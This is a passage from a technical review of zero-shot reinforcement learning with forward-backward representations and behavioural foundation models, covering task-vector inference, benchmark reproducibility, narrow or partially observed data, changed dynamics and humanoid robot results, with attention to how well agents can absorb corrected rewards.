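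Bendib and colleagues instead take a stretch of recorded behaviour, add up its discounted features, and scale the total to length 1. The resulting task vector rewards the agent for repeating that behaviour. Drawing practice tasks this way improved zero-shot scores by an average of 20% across several environments and methods, without changing how the agents learned their features.

This could make an agent worse at avoiding things. Suppose again that the robot's features are the dust it picks up and the dust it spills, which total (8, 0) for turning left and (10, 20) for turning right. Its practice tasks would be (1, 0) and about (0.45, 0.89). The first ignores spilling and the second rewards it, so the robot would have practised nothing like the designer's correction, (1, −1). Learned features can take negative values, so a real agent might also practise tasks with penalties, but an average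 gain on tasks such as walking and jumping wouldn't reveal the problem.

### Improving only the task vector

An agent may already have a good policy for a reward but fail to select it. Some methods therefore keep the pretrained networks fixed and search for a better task vector.

One of these is BLS, the adjustment by Tu and colleagues that separates high-reward states from low-reward ones. It improved results on 18 of 20 DeepMind Control tasks and raised the OGBench average for all five methods they tried it with. In a medium-sized ant maze, the success rate rose from 78% to 89% for FB and from 63% to 83% for TD-JEPA. But in the large maze with only short recorded journeys, FB's success rate fell from 51.5% to 45.7%.

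BLS needs only labelled states and takes very little time. The user has to decide which rewards count as high and how far the task vector may move from the regression estimate. The best distance is smaller when most states have some reward than when few do.

*Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* uses FB to estimate how often each policy would visit the recorded states, then searches for the task vector with the highest estimated return. The paper reports that this method scores higher than other zero-shot agents on ExORL, especially on long tasks. It calls the method fully offline, but the procedure takes starting states from the environment and runs the policy in them. The estimate depends only on the action the policy chooses in each starting state, so recorded starting states would probably work just as well.

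Sikchi and colleagues' fast adaptation methods, from 2025, need new interaction with the environment. ReLA runs the policy in the environment, trains a small network to predict the value that the task vector failed to capture, and uses that network to correct the vector. LoLA tries many task vectors for a fixed number of steps each and moves towards those that yield the most reward. Jajoo and colleagues report that this kind of adaptation improves on the original zero-shot policy by 10% to 40%.

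ReLA and LoLA are therefore no longer zero-shot, since they learn from experience gathered after the reward is known. BLS and *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* also do some optimisation at that stage, but without further interaction with the environment. This difference matters if the new reward may be faulty, because with ReLA or LoLA the agent has to pursue that reward in the environment to improve its behaviour, which could do damage outside a simulator.

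Ordinary fine-tuning is another option if new interaction is acceptable. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned one-step FB on two tasks: making the quadruped jump, and opening a drawer and a window. It learned about 2.25 times as efficiently as TD3 trained from scratch, and the two performed about equally well by the end of training.

### Why scores for the same method disagree

Before any improvement to the task vector, FB's success rate in the ordinary large maze is 25% in Zheng and colleagues' paper, 37% in Bagatella and colleagues' and 52% in Tu and colleagues'. That range is wider than most of the gains described above, and other disagreements between papers are even larger. The table compares scores from the code that Zheng and colleagues wrote for all their methods with those in the TD-JEPA paper.

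| Tasks | Method | Shared code, 2026 | TD-JEPA paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | FB | 271 | 673 |
| Cheetah | TD-JEPA | 185 | 689 |
| Quadruped | FB | 246 | 596 |
| Quadruped | TD-JEPA | 461 | 691 |
| Moving one cube | FB | 2% | 49.6% |
| Moving one cube | TD-JEPA | 8% | 34.2% |

The tasks in this table are the same in both sets of tests, so something other than a difference in tasks must explain the gaps. Elsewhere, papers sometimes use the same name for different tasks, such as when the walker has to flip in one set of tests and spin in the other.

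One difference is the length of training. Zheng and colleagues trained each agent on states for a million updates, while TD-JEPA's released settings for the DeepMind Control tasks use three million. But when Yao and colleagues ran TD-JEPA's official code, it averaged 568 after a quarter of its training and 639 at the end, so shorter training would explain only a small part of a fall from 689 to 185.

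Implementation and settings probably matter more. Zheng and colleagues reimplemented the methods because earlier papers had reported inconsistent results, and used the same settings for all of them where possible. Shared settings are fair in one sense, but they may suit some methods better than others. In the paper's tests, removing the penalty for departing from recorded actions multiplied one-step FB's ExORL scores by about 1.6. Removing the penalty on correlated features raised its success rate on some OGBench tasks by up to a factor of two.

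Running the original code doesn't always reproduce the published scores. Yao and colleagues used it to train one-step FB and got 364 on the cheetah, close to the 378 published by Zheng and colleagues, but only 314 on the quadruped, compared with a published 645. The rerun's average across the DeepMind Control tasks peaked at 329 after 400,000 updates and fell to 216 by a million. Zheng and colleagues averaged their scores over three points late in training, so they weren't reporting an early peak. However, they used 100,000 labelled samples to specify each task, ten times as many as in the rerun, which may account for some of the difference.

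Chance also affects the scores. The rerun of TD-JEPA scored 32.0% on OGBench, compared with a published 38.0%, and a second evaluation of the same trained agents gave 30.3%. Yao and colleagues used three random seeds, fewer than were used for the published averages.

As a result, some rankings depend on which scores one accepts. ABI's score of 655 on the DeepMind Control tasks is higher than TD-JEPA's rerun score but lower than its published one. On the quadruped, one-step FB beats FB 645 to 246 in one paper and loses 314 to 596 in the other. A gain like BLS's, over a baseline that the same researchers trained with the same code, is better evidence than a lead over a score copied from another paper.

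Tuning also makes the scores somewhat optimistic. Zheng and colleagues chose some settings separately for each group of tasks, and TD-JEPA's official procedure also tries several settings for each dataset. Choosing between settings requires scoring agents on tasks with known rewards. A designer who pretrains an agent before knowing the reward can do this only on tasks that they hope will be similar to the eventual one.

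### How the test rewards compare with rewards people get wrong

Most of these tests reward one simple behavior, such as moving at a certain speed or reaching a place. A few are more complex, such as steering a point around a loop or a square. Bendib and colleagues observe that the tasks in such benchmarks are usually variations on what the body can plausibly do, such as different gaits, jumps and flips.

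The rewards that people misspecify are often harder to encode than a benchmark reward like "run". The self-driving rewards that Knox and colleagues studied were weighted sums of several considerations, and some of Pan and colleagues' faulty rewards went wrong only because one weight was too small. To benefit from a correction to such a weight, an agent must preserve the balance between terms, such as a large reward for speed and a small penalty for sharp acceleration. An agent whose encoding loses small penalties could still score well on "run", which has none.

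A common way of encoding rewards could even cause this. Before computing the task vector, Zheng and colleagues multiply each sample's reward by a weight that rises exponentially with the reward. This helps the agent focus on the best states and suits rewards between 0 and 1, like those for walking and running. But even at the mildest setting they tried, a sample with a reward of 1 gets about 400 times the weight of one with a reward of −1. If the designer of the cleaning robot added a penalty for spilling, this encoding would give spills almost no weight.

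OGBench tasks can involve several steps, such as opening a drawer and putting a cube inside, but they specify only the final arrangement of the objects. An arm that hits the window with the cube on the way still succeeds. In the tests by Yao and colleagues, the agent succeeds if it reaches the goal at any moment, so it would also succeed if it then took the cube back out of the drawer.

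## Results with narrow data, hidden state or changed physics

Most agents in these benchmarks trained on large, varied datasets, received exact measurements of their state, and faced the same physics in testing as in training. A robot in practical use may have none of these advantages.

### Actions missing from the data

Exploring with a physical machine can be slow, expensive or dangerous, so a designer may prefer to train on existing logs. These usually come from a controller doing one job, so they contain little information about what other actions would have done. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (Jeen, Bewley and Cullen, 2024) studied what FB learns from small or narrow datasets.

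FB's training assumes that the agent's next action will be whichever looks best for the task vector $z$. If that action isn't in the data, its predicted visits are only a guess. Like a planner with an inaccurate model, the policy favours actions whose guesses are too high, and training passes the error back to earlier states. An agent limited to a fixed dataset can't try the action and discover the mistake.

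Suppose every record of the cleaning robot at the junction shows it turning left. The robot learns that turning left is worth 8 under the true reward. It has no data on turning right, so it might estimate that turning right leads to 12 discounted visits to room L, worth 9.6. It would then turn right and earn −10.

An agent trained for one reward can make the same mistake, but it needs only one good policy, and the logs may contain the right actions for it. FB has a different policy for each of many task vectors, so many more of its policies will choose actions that the data doesn't cover. All these policies share the same two functions, so errors in one policy can affect the others.

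In a simulated maze, FB's predicted values rose as the dataset became smaller and less varied, even though the agents performed badly. In another test, the researchers deleted every leftward movement from a varied maze dataset. The remaining data contained enough information to learn how to reach two goals, but FB reached neither.

### A penalty for unfamiliar actions

The proposed remedy adapts conservative Q-learning (CQL), an existing method for learning a single task from fixed data. At each training step, the algorithm does the following:

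1. It draws states from the data and task vectors at random.
2. It finds actions that currently have high predicted values for those tasks, whether or not they appear in the data.
3. It lowers the values of those actions and raises the values of the recorded ones.
4. It combines this adjustment with the ordinary FB update.

Apart from a term that stops step 2 from settling on a single action, the penalty is

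$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{s \sim D,\,a \sim \mu,\,z}\left[F(s,a,z)^{\top}z\right] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim D,\,z}\left[F(s,a,z)^{\top}z\right]\right)$$

where $D$ is the data, $\mu$ is the distribution of high-valued actions and $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty. Fixed values of $\alpha$ gave unreliable results, so the algorithm adjusts it during training.

This version is called *value-conservative* FB. A *measure-conservative* version replaces the last $z$ in each term with $B(s^+)$ for a random state $s^+$, which lowers the predicted visits after unfamiliar actions. Fewer predicted visits mean a lower value only if rewards are never negative, which Jeen and colleagues assume. Suppose a recorded action is worth −3 and an unrecorded one is worth −10. If training reduces the predicted visits after the unrecorded action to almost nothing, its estimated value rises to nearly 0 and the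 agent takes it. The value-conservative version is therefore better when a designer corrects a reward by adding penalties, because it lowers values directly.

The main tests covered 17 tasks with the walker, the quadruped, the Jaco arm and a maze. The three datasets came from an algorithm that seeks out novel states (RND), one that learns distinguishable skills (DIAYN), and random actions. The table gives averages of the middle half of the scores.

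| Training data | FB | Measure-conservative FB | Value-conservative FB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 records from each dataset | 99 | 136 | 148 |
| All three full datasets | 256 | 271 | 267 |
| Full RND data | 389 | 396 | 390 |
| Full DIAYN data | 269 | 283 | 280 |
| Full random-action data | 111 | 133 | 131 |

FB lost more than half its score when trained on small samples, and the value-conservative penalty recovered just under a third of the loss. FB with the penalty also scored 20% higher than CQL, which was given the rewards and trained separately on each task. However, nearly every method did badly on the small sample of random actions, presumably because a penalty can't supply information that the data lacks.

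The researchers also tested on D4RL, a benchmark whose recordings come from agents pursuing a single task. They used that same task for the test. FB scored only 10% of what CQL did. The penalties multiplied FB's score by 5.6 and 6.8, but both versions still did worse than CQL. These recordings are probably the closest to a working controller's logs, so the advantage over CQL in the other tests may not carry over to practice.

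The penalty may also make a reward harder to correct. If a faulty sensor has led the cleaning robot to turn right every time, the penalty lowers the value of turning left, even under the corrected reward. For the robot to learn the environment only once, its data must include behaviour that the old reward discouraged.

### Exploration guided by FB's own uncertainty

Designers usually collect FB's data with a separate exploration algorithm, which takes no account of what FB has yet to learn. Armengol Urpí, Vlastelica and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration*, let FB choose its own data. They train several forward functions $F_1, \dots, F_K$ and measure their disagreement about the value of a policy:

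$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\left(F_k(s,a,z) - \bar{F}(s,a,z)\right)^{\top}z\right)^2$$

Here $\bar{F}$ is the average of the forward functions. They all share one backward function, because separate FB models can make identical predictions with different forward functions, which would look like disagreement.

The agent draws many random task vectors, follows the policy with the greatest disagreement for 100 steps, and chooses again. It adds the new records to its data and keeps training. This agent looks for policies whose long-run value is uncertain, whereas Plan2Explore looks for states where its predictions of the next observation disagree.

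Armengol Urpí and colleagues tested the method on 15 tasks with five simulated bodies, using ten random seeds. On all five bodies, it learned from fewer steps than FB with randomly chosen task vectors, though the advantage was smaller on the cheetah. Its final scores were similar or better, so the main benefit was faster learning. Choosing actions at random worked much worse than choosing policies at random.

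This kind of exploration can still miss something a later reward depends on. If the backward function doesn't represent spilled dust, none of the forward functions will predict spills, so their predictions can't differ on them.

### Hidden state

A robot's sensors may be noisy, fail briefly or miss objects behind furniture. Jeen distinguishes two failures in a thesis chapter on such problems. In *state misidentification*, the forward function and the policy receive incomplete observations, so the agent can't infer its current state or predict where its actions will lead. In *task misidentification*, the backward function receives incomplete observations, so the agent associates rewards with the wrong states and computes the wrong task vector.

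Task misidentification can undo a correction even when every label is right. For example, the correction is lost if the cleaning robot's sensor gives the same reading in both rooms. The same thing happened when the robot's only feature had the same value in both rooms.

The remedy is to give the agent a memory. In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability*, Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2025) gave the forward function, the backward function and the policy each a gated recurrent unit, a small network that keeps a running summary of observations and actions. They trained the agent on 32-step sequences. The data must therefore be sequences rather than unconnected steps, and the reward labels apply to the last step of each sequence.

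The researchers either added noise to the state measurements or blanked out the whole observation with 20% probability at each step. The table compares ordinary FB, FB given its last four observations and actions, FB with memory, and FB given the exact state.

| Body | Problem | FB | Last four steps | Memory | Exact state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | Noise | 339 | 427 | 434 | 637 |
| Walker | Blanks | 76 | 519 | 511 | 637 |
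| Cheetah | Noise | 213 | 116 | 150 | 474 |
| Cheetah | Blanks | 182 | 109 | 173 | 474 |
| Quadruped | Noise | 155 | 522 | 711 | 729 |
| Quadruped | Blanks | 117 | 345 | 673 | 729 |

Memory nearly restored the quadruped's performance, but on the cheetah it did no better than ordinary FB. Adding memory also increased training time from about 6 hours to 20. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, worked less well as memory than the recurrent units, and training collapsed when both the forward and backward functions used them.

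Only the observations were unreliable in these tests, and the data came from an algorithm that explores thoroughly. Jeen and colleagues expect memory to help less when the data is also narrow. An agent can't learn to infer its hidden state from data that doesn't show how different states behave.

### Changed physics and layouts

The same paper tested changes in the agent's body. The researchers trained agents on data from bodies with 0.5 and 1.5 times the usual mass and damping, then tested them at the usual values and at twice those values. They didn't tell the agents which values applied.

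At the usual values, ordinary FB did about as well on the walker and cheetah as an FB agent trained on data from those exact conditions. On the quadruped it scored 551, while the other agent scored 729. At double the usual values, which were outside the training range, ordinary FB scored 316 on the walker, 369 on the cheetah and 333 on the quadruped. Adding memory raised these scores to 478, 586 and 704, presumably because the agent could infer how heavy its body was from how it had just moved.

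For the cheetah and quadruped, FB with memory beat agents trained on data from the heavier bodies. Jeen and colleagues suspect that the exploration algorithm had trouble moving those bodies and so collected poorer data. An agent trained once can therefore handle moderate changes if its training data includes some variation and it can work out which conditions apply.

A change of layout can be harder, because the same action may lead somewhere else. Suppose half the cleaning robot's data comes from a mirror-image house, where turning left leads to the room it should avoid. FB averages the two houses and predicts five discounted visits to each room for either turn. Under the true reward, both turns are worth 5 × 0.8 − 5 × 1 = −1, so the robot has no basis for choosing in either house, even though it trained in both.

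*Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem *interference*. Its remedy, Belief-FB, trains a transformer to summarise a set of recorded steps as a list of numbers, $h$, that describes the current environment. The summary ignores the order of the steps and contains no rewards. The forward function receives $h$ along with the task vector. Giving $h$ to the backward function as well worsened the results.

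The second method, Rotation-FB, also draws its practice task vectors from directions close to $h$. Policies for different environments then occupy different regions of task-vector space and interfere less with each other.

The researchers tested these methods on new layouts of a four-room grid and a maze, on an ant in new wind directions, and on an OGBench scene with lower friction than in training. Higher scores are better, and the ant's scores use a different scale from the rest.

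| Method | Four rooms | Maze | Ant in wind | Lower friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB | 0.15 | 0.10 | 250 | 0.20 |
| HILP | 0.20 | 0.25 | 410 | 0.30 |
| FB told which training environment it is in | 0.10 | 0.08 | 50 | 0.00 |
| Belief-FB | 0.40 | 0.45 | 550 | 0.45 |
| Rotation-FB | 0.61 | 0.55 | 640 | 0.55 |

The agent that was told which training environment it was in scored at least 0.90 in training on the four rooms, the maze and the friction test, but failed in new conditions. Evidently, a description inferred from how an environment behaves helps the agent in unknown environments, while a label for each known environment doesn't. Belief-FB improved quickly as the number of training layouts rose to about 25, then levelled off.

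Belief-FB and Rotation-FB update no parameters in a new environment, but they need a recording of random movement there before they can act on a reward. In the four-room and maze tests, they did poorly if the recording was shorter than a full episode of 100 steps. That many random steps could damage a physical robot or its surroundings. Bobrin and colleagues note that random movement might also reveal too little about more complex environments.

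The four-room grid is small and has no randomness, and the researchers acknowledge that they tested a narrow set of changes. Their theoretical guarantee also assumes that the training data covers the starting states and actions of the new environment.

One-step models can have similar trouble. *Before We Adapt* (2026) describes earlier work where Dreamer, which learns its policy from simulated experience, adapted poorly to unfamiliar conditions. In response, the researchers built a version that receives information about those conditions.

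### Updating what the agent has learned

When the data is too narrow, the designer would rather improve the existing agent than start again. Jeen trained FB agents on 100,000 records of random actions, then continued training them on the full RND dataset. After 250,000 further updates, they did no better than agents trained from scratch on the new data. In another experiment, agents gathered 250,000 new steps themselves, and none of the methods consistently improved on its starting score.

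Data from random actions is a poor starting point, and an agent that had begun with better data might have adapted more easily. Still, these results suggest that revising an agent's knowledge of its environment may take as much work as learning it again. That work may be needed when a robot moves to another building, though not when only its reward changes.

A good exploration policy could make the new data easier to collect. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026) distinguishes between discovering every state at some point in training and ending with a policy that still visits them all. Its method, ROVER, aims for the second, so the final policy can collect a fresh dataset covering the whole environment. The comparisons with other exploration methods used small simulated environments, a set of rooms and a maze.

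An agent can also keep learning while it works. Another chapter of Jeen's thesis describes PEARL, which controls heating and cooling in simulated buildings with no earlier data. PEARL explores for three hours (18 ten-minute steps), then plans with a one-step model that it updates daily for a year. It could cut annual emissions by about 30% compared with a conventional controller while keeping the building comfortable.

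However, PEARL uses its reward even while exploring, because it chooses the plans whose predicted rewards are most uncertain. If the reward left out humidity, for example, PEARL's exploration would not be aimed at learning how its actions affect humidity.

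## Results on simulated and physical humanoids

Humanoid robots combine most of these difficulties. They have dozens of joints, their sensors miss part of their state, and no simulator matches their physics exactly. They also fall over easily, so an agent that explores without guidance rarely collects useful data, and FB then tends to learn only a few poor policies. Researchers have made FB work on humanoids by adding recordings of human movement and, for physical robots, penalties for unsafe behaviour. Both influence how the agent behaves before anyone specifies a task, though neither is a task reward.

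### Learning from recorded human movement

*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati et al., 2025) introduces Meta Motivo, a behavioural foundation model for a simulated human body. The training method, FB-CPR, lets the agent collect its own data in the simulator while it learns. It also uses 8,902 motion-capture clips, about 29 hours of people walking, dancing and going about daily activities. The clips record body positions but no actions, rewards or task names.

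Training steers the agent towards these clips as follows:

1. It encodes each clip as a task vector $z$ by averaging the backward function $B$ over the clip's states.
2. A network called a *discriminator*, $D(s,z)$, estimates the probability that a state paired with $z$ came from the clips and not from the agent following $\pi_z$.
3. The agent receives a motion reward of $\log\frac{D}{1-D}$. This is 1.4 when $D$ is 0.8, zero when $D$ is 0.5, and −2.2 when $D$ is 0.1.
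4. A separate value function, $Q_D$, learns the discounted sum of these motion rewards.
5. The policy learns to choose actions that maximise $F(s,a,z)^{\top}z + \alpha\,Q_D(s,a,z)$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the motion reward.

The discriminator takes $z$ as an input so that the policy for a walking clip has to look like walking, not just like any human movement. Without this input, the agent was worse at following recorded motions but about as good at maximising rewards. The agent also trains on task vectors drawn at random and on others drawn from states it has visited, so it learns behaviours that are not in the clips.

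Removing the FB term $F^{\top}z$ from the policy's objective lowered scores on both reward and motion-tracking tasks. Tirinzoni and colleagues also trained an offline version of FB on all 30 million steps that an FB-CPR agent had collected. It did much worse than FB-CPR after the same number of updates, so the benefit of FB-CPR doesn't come from its data alone.

### Scores and human judgements

The tests covered 45 rewards, 50 goal poses and 990 motions that the agent hadn't seen. The baselines were agents trained separately on each task, using TD3 for rewards and poses and PHC, a specialised tracking method, for motions. A motion counted as tracked if the body stayed within a set distance of it throughout.

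| Test | Task-specific agents | FB-CPR | Larger FB-CPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return on rewards | 250 | 152 | 180 |
| Goal poses reached | 98% | 48% | 66% |
| Unseen motions tracked | 94% | 83% | 84% |

FB-CPR reached 61% of TD3's return on average with 25 million parameters, and 72% with 288 million. Averaged over all the measures, the smaller model scored 73.4% of the best task-specific results. The comparison is demanding because the researchers used the best of five TD3 runs for each reward and pose.

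A planner with access to the true simulator earned about 18% more reward than FB-CPR, but it needed at least 30 minutes for a ten-second episode. FB-CPR took 12 seconds, mostly to calculate the rewards of sampled states. Someone revising a reward could therefore try dozens of versions in an afternoon with FB-CPR, but only a few with the planner.

Some of the lost return comes from choosing the wrong policy. BLS, Tu and colleagues' method for adjusting the task vector, improved FB-CPR's results on 42 of the 45 rewards and took 1.4 seconds per task. Crawling was among the tasks that improved most. Tirinzoni and colleagues had reported that FB-CPR performs poorly on movement on the ground, which is very different from most of its motion data. Evidently, though, it had learned better ways to crawl than the ones its original task vectors selected.

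The researchers asked 50 people to compare clips of FB-CPR and TD3 doing the same tasks, because returns don't measure whether people would be happy with the behaviour. The evaluators judged that the two agents succeeded about equally often on the reward tasks, despite the large gap in return. They found FB-CPR more human-like in 83% of these cases and TD3 in 4%. On the goal poses, they preferred FB-CPR's movement in 69% of cases and TD3's in 6%, although TD3 reached more of the goals.

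Tirinzoni and colleagues attribute this to underspecified rewards. A reward for moving forward at a certain speed doesn't specify how to move, so TD3 can use whatever movement scores best. FB-CPR favors human-like movement, which it learns from motion data. If the designer wanted ordinary walking, that data supplies a part of the true reward that the written reward omits. This is some of the best evidence that a pretrained agent can reduce the harm from an imperfect reward, though it concerns only the style of movement. Clips of a simulated body can't show whether an agent would recognize a wrong goal, and an agent can pursue a wrong goal with human-like movement.

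### From simulation to a physical robot

FB-CPR's simulated agent knows the exact position and velocity of every body part, which a physical robot doesn't. In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 controlled joints. They trained entirely in simulation, using 40 motion recordings totaling 2.4 hours, and made four main changes to the method.

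The policy receives recent sensor readings and actions, covering four past steps, so it can partly infer what the sensors don't measure. The forward function and the other value functions can also use the full simulated state, because only the policy has to run on the robot.

The simulator randomly changes the friction, the joint positions, the mass of each body part (by up to 5%) and the torso's centre of mass (by up to 2 centimetres). It also adds sensor noise and pushes the robot at random.

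The motion discriminator works much as it does in FB-CPR, and also guides exploration towards human-like movement. The robot begins 30% of its training episodes in a fallen position to give it practice at standing up.

**Safety penalties.** The designers wrote penalties for six things: joints near their limits, abrupt changes of action, body parts touching each other, tilted feet, rolled ankles and slipping feet. A further value function, $Q_R$, learns their discounted sum. The policy then maximises

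$$F(s,a,z)^{\top}z + \lambda_D\,Q_D(s,a,z) + \lambda_R\,Q_R(s,a,z)$$

where $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_R$ set the strength of the motion reward and the penalties. For simplicity, the formula leaves out the history.

Removing the penalties made little difference in simulation, and some scores even rose, but the penalties were essential on the physical robot. Without them, the robot used large motor commands that the simulator doesn't model accurately, placed its feet badly and became highly unstable.

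### Why rewards suffered most

Li and colleagues compared the deployable model with an idealised one that always had access to the full state and was trained and run under fixed physics. The table gives tracking and pose errors (lower is better) and average returns for 24 rewards (maximum 500).

| Model | Test conditions | Tracking error | Return on rewards | Pose error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idealised | Fixed physics | 1.075 | 299 | 1.029 |
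| Deployable | Randomised physics | 1.102 | 222 | 1.139 |
| Deployable | Randomised physics, different simulator | 1.079 | 207 | 1.104 |

In the original simulator, the deployable model was 2.47% worse at tracking, 25.86% worse on rewards and 10.65% worse on poses. The comparison doesn't show how much of each gap is due to limited sensing and how much to randomised physics.

The drop on rewards is large partly because many of them are sparse. A reward for standing still, for example, requires zero velocity with the pelvis above 60 centimetres, so a robot that sways or drifts can lose much of its return. Small errors in movement affect an average tracking error less.

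Li and colleagues also suspect the step that turns a reward into a task vector. Computing the vector for a pose uses only the target, but computing it for a reward means averaging over 400,000 states from the robot's training records. Those records come from bodies with varying masses, friction and sensor noise, which could make the average less reliable.

Each new sample of states gives a slightly different task vector, so one reward can produce several policies. The effect was small for a reward for walking forward at 0.3 metres per second. For standing still, most of the policies worked but a few did very badly. On the physical robot, repeated inference from a single reward for raising the arms produced visibly different movements. Li and colleagues present these as alternative good solutions, which is reasonable when the reward leaves the choice open. But a designer who corrects a reward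 and sees the behaviour change may not know whether the correction or the new sample caused it. Using the same sampled states before and after a correction would avoid this problem, and saving the task vector of an approved policy would keep that policy from changing later.

The better source for the sample also depended on the movement. In further tests, states from the human recordings gave better policies for walking in various directions, while states from the robot's own training records were better for turning on the spot, crouching and moving with a low pelvis. Recordings of ordinary human movement presumably contain too few states from these last three movements. A designer with an unusual correction would do well to try both sources.

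In another set of models, lengthening the task vector from 32 to 512 numbers raised average return from 214 to 307, but lengthening it further to 1,024 reduced the return to 252. A search for better task vectors let the largest model match or beat smaller ones on the selected tasks, so it had learned good policies that the usual averaging failed to find.

### What the physical trials measured

On the physical G1, Li and colleagues measured how closely the robot followed six recorded motions, including dances, marching and fast walking. The average error was 1.14 radians, 42% higher than the 0.80 measured for the same motions in randomised simulation. The error is a Euclidean distance over all 29 joints, so dividing it by the square root of 29 gives a fairer estimate of the typical error per joint than dividing it by 29. By this estimate, the error rises from about 9 degrees in simulation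 to 12 on the robot, which is still good enough for recognisable dancing and walking. Li and colleagues divide by 29 and describe the gap as only 0.0117 radians per joint.

The reward-following trials on the robot were qualitative. The researchers gave it rewards for moving at certain speeds, holding its wrists at certain heights, sitting and crouching. They also added rewards together, for instance to make it walk backwards with its arms raised. Photographs and videos show it doing these things, but the paper reports no returns or success rates for these trials. The robot also stayed upright when kicked, stepped back after a hard push, and stood up again after someone pulled it to the ground. These demonstrations show that a reward can select sensible behaviour on real hardware, but not how often it does. The 25.86% drop was measured in simulation and does not include any further loss on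 the robot.

The researchers also tested the robot with a 4-kilogram weight fixed to its torso. With the original task vector for standing on one leg, it lost stability and hit something within five seconds. They then searched for a better task vector with the cross-entropy method, which V-JEPA 2's planner also uses, and added a reward for keeping the right foot more than 15 centimetres off the ground without touching anything. With the new vector, the robot balanced for more than 15 seconds.

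Li and colleagues make clear that this result is few-shot, because the search needs new trial episodes after the task is known. Their method runs those trials in the simulator, so finding a good vector doesn't require the physical robot to fall repeatedly. The networks stay the same, but someone has to know about the weight and simulate it.

### Robots since BFM-Zero

Three systems from 2026 extend this work to a robot with no motion data, to uneven ground and to moving objects. Each required its designers to make further choices before the final reward was specified.

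Large collections of motion capture exist for people but not for four-legged robots. In *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Armengol Urpí and colleagues (2026) trained FB for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, without any recordings. With random task vectors, the robot explored few behaviours and dragged its feet. The researchers added a hand-written movement reward to discourage dragging, but the robot then explored even less, and they suspect the reward favoured standing still. If so, they had introduced a misspecified reward into training that was meant to be reward-free.

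To solve this, the researchers sent the robot towards states it had rarely visited. This method had the best average score on speed-following tasks and helped most at high speeds. On tilting tasks, it did about as well as the best alternative. But the researchers chose which quantities the robot would explore: horizontal velocity before the speed tests, and body tilt before the tilting tests. For the speed tests, they also ignored states where the robot leaned more than 21.5 degrees. These choices kept exploration useful but required knowing what kind of task would follow. On the physical robot, they demonstrated combinations such as walking forward with the body pitched at 15 degrees, but did not report success rates.

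*P-BFM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) added a depth camera to a G1 so that it could climb stairs and cross slopes. The policy receives terrain data but the backward function doesn't, so a reward for walking forward gives the same task vector on any terrain, and the policy adapts its steps. The task vector alone controlled direction and speed poorly, and the robot drifted off course or stepped in place before obstacles. The researchers therefore added separate commands for heading and speed, with their own hand-written training rewards.

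On unseen motions in simulation, this robot's heading was off by 6.7 degrees on average, compared with 28.9 for an FB-based controller without terrain vision. It recovered from 61.4% of disturbances, compared with 16.6%. Removing the heading commands raised its heading error to 14.6 degrees. These figures measure motion tracking. The physical test of a reward, for moving forward over steps at a chosen pelvis height, was a demonstration. Because $B$ leaves out the terrain, a designer making later corrections could use a reward alone to ask for slower walking, but not to keep the robot off a particular step.

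*I-BFM* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes objects in the state, so rewards can refer to a box's position and the robot's contact with it. A trial succeeded if the box ended within 20 centimetres of its target. The table compares simulation results for the paper's model and OmniContact, a system that plans intermediate movements.

| Task | I-BFM | OmniContact |
|---|---|---|
| Carry a box | 94.3% | 92.7% |
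| Carry a box after being knocked down | 89.3% | 1.3% |
| Push a box | 75.0% | 42.0% |
| Kick a box | 70.0% | 1.3% |

The two systems carry objects about equally well when undisturbed, but I-BFM recovers better. After a fall, the robot keeps pursuing the same reward from its new position and doesn't have to return to a planned path. Han and colleagues also ran the model on a physical G1 with a 0.7-kilogram box. The robot retried a failed lift and went after the box when someone moved it. The researchers report only a minor loss of performance compared with simulation, but give no success rates for the physical robot.

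To get these results, the researchers divided each task into phases and wrote a reward for each one, rather than using a single reward for delivering the box. Carrying, for example, has separate rewards for grasping, transporting, lowering and releasing. The controller switches between their task vectors based on the box's distance, the robot's contact with it and the robot's progress. This is a form of reward design and leaves many opportunities for mistakes, but a designer could change one phase without retraining the robot.

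### Preferences built in before the task

Pretraining these robots did not require the test reward, so it was reward-free in the sense that matters for changing tasks quickly. But their policies also learned to satisfy preferences that a later task reward can't remove. Touati and Ollivier's guarantee covers a policy that maximises $F^{\top}z$ alone, so a policy that maximises BFM-Zero's combined objective may not be the best one for the task reward, even if FB learns perfectly.

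These preferences could outweigh a corrected reward. Under the true reward, turning left at the cleaning robot's junction is worth 18 more than turning right. Suppose the people in its motion data nearly always turned right, and the motion term adds 20 to the value of turning right. The robot would then turn right, even with the correct reward and a perfect model of both rooms. The designer could scale up the task reward, but many of these systems rescale every task vector to the same length, which would cancel the change.

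Preferences about the machine's physical limits are the most worth fixing in advance. A joint near its limit behaves unpredictably and may break, whatever the robot is doing. If these limits were left to the task reward, the designer would have to restate them for every task and might leave one out. Fixed penalties are also easier to test than a task reward, because the same penalty applies to everything the robot does. In BFM-Zero, they also included information about the physical world that the simulator lacked.

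A plausible penalty can still be wrong for some tasks. Slipping feet are bad for walking but might be useful on ice, and discouraging one fault can encourage another, as the Go2 results show. An error in the penalty affects every task, whereas an error in a task reward affects only that task.

Fixing a preference for human motion in advance is more debatable. It makes a humanoid's behaviour easier to predict and helps an agent learn to balance, which unguided exploration rarely does. But it also favours the movements that happened to be recorded. For FB-CPR, Tirinzoni and colleagues removed clips that involved objects and trained a body that couldn't perceive any. The motion reward would also discourage a robot from squeezing under a table or walking in an efficient but unfamiliar way, even if its designer wanted it to.

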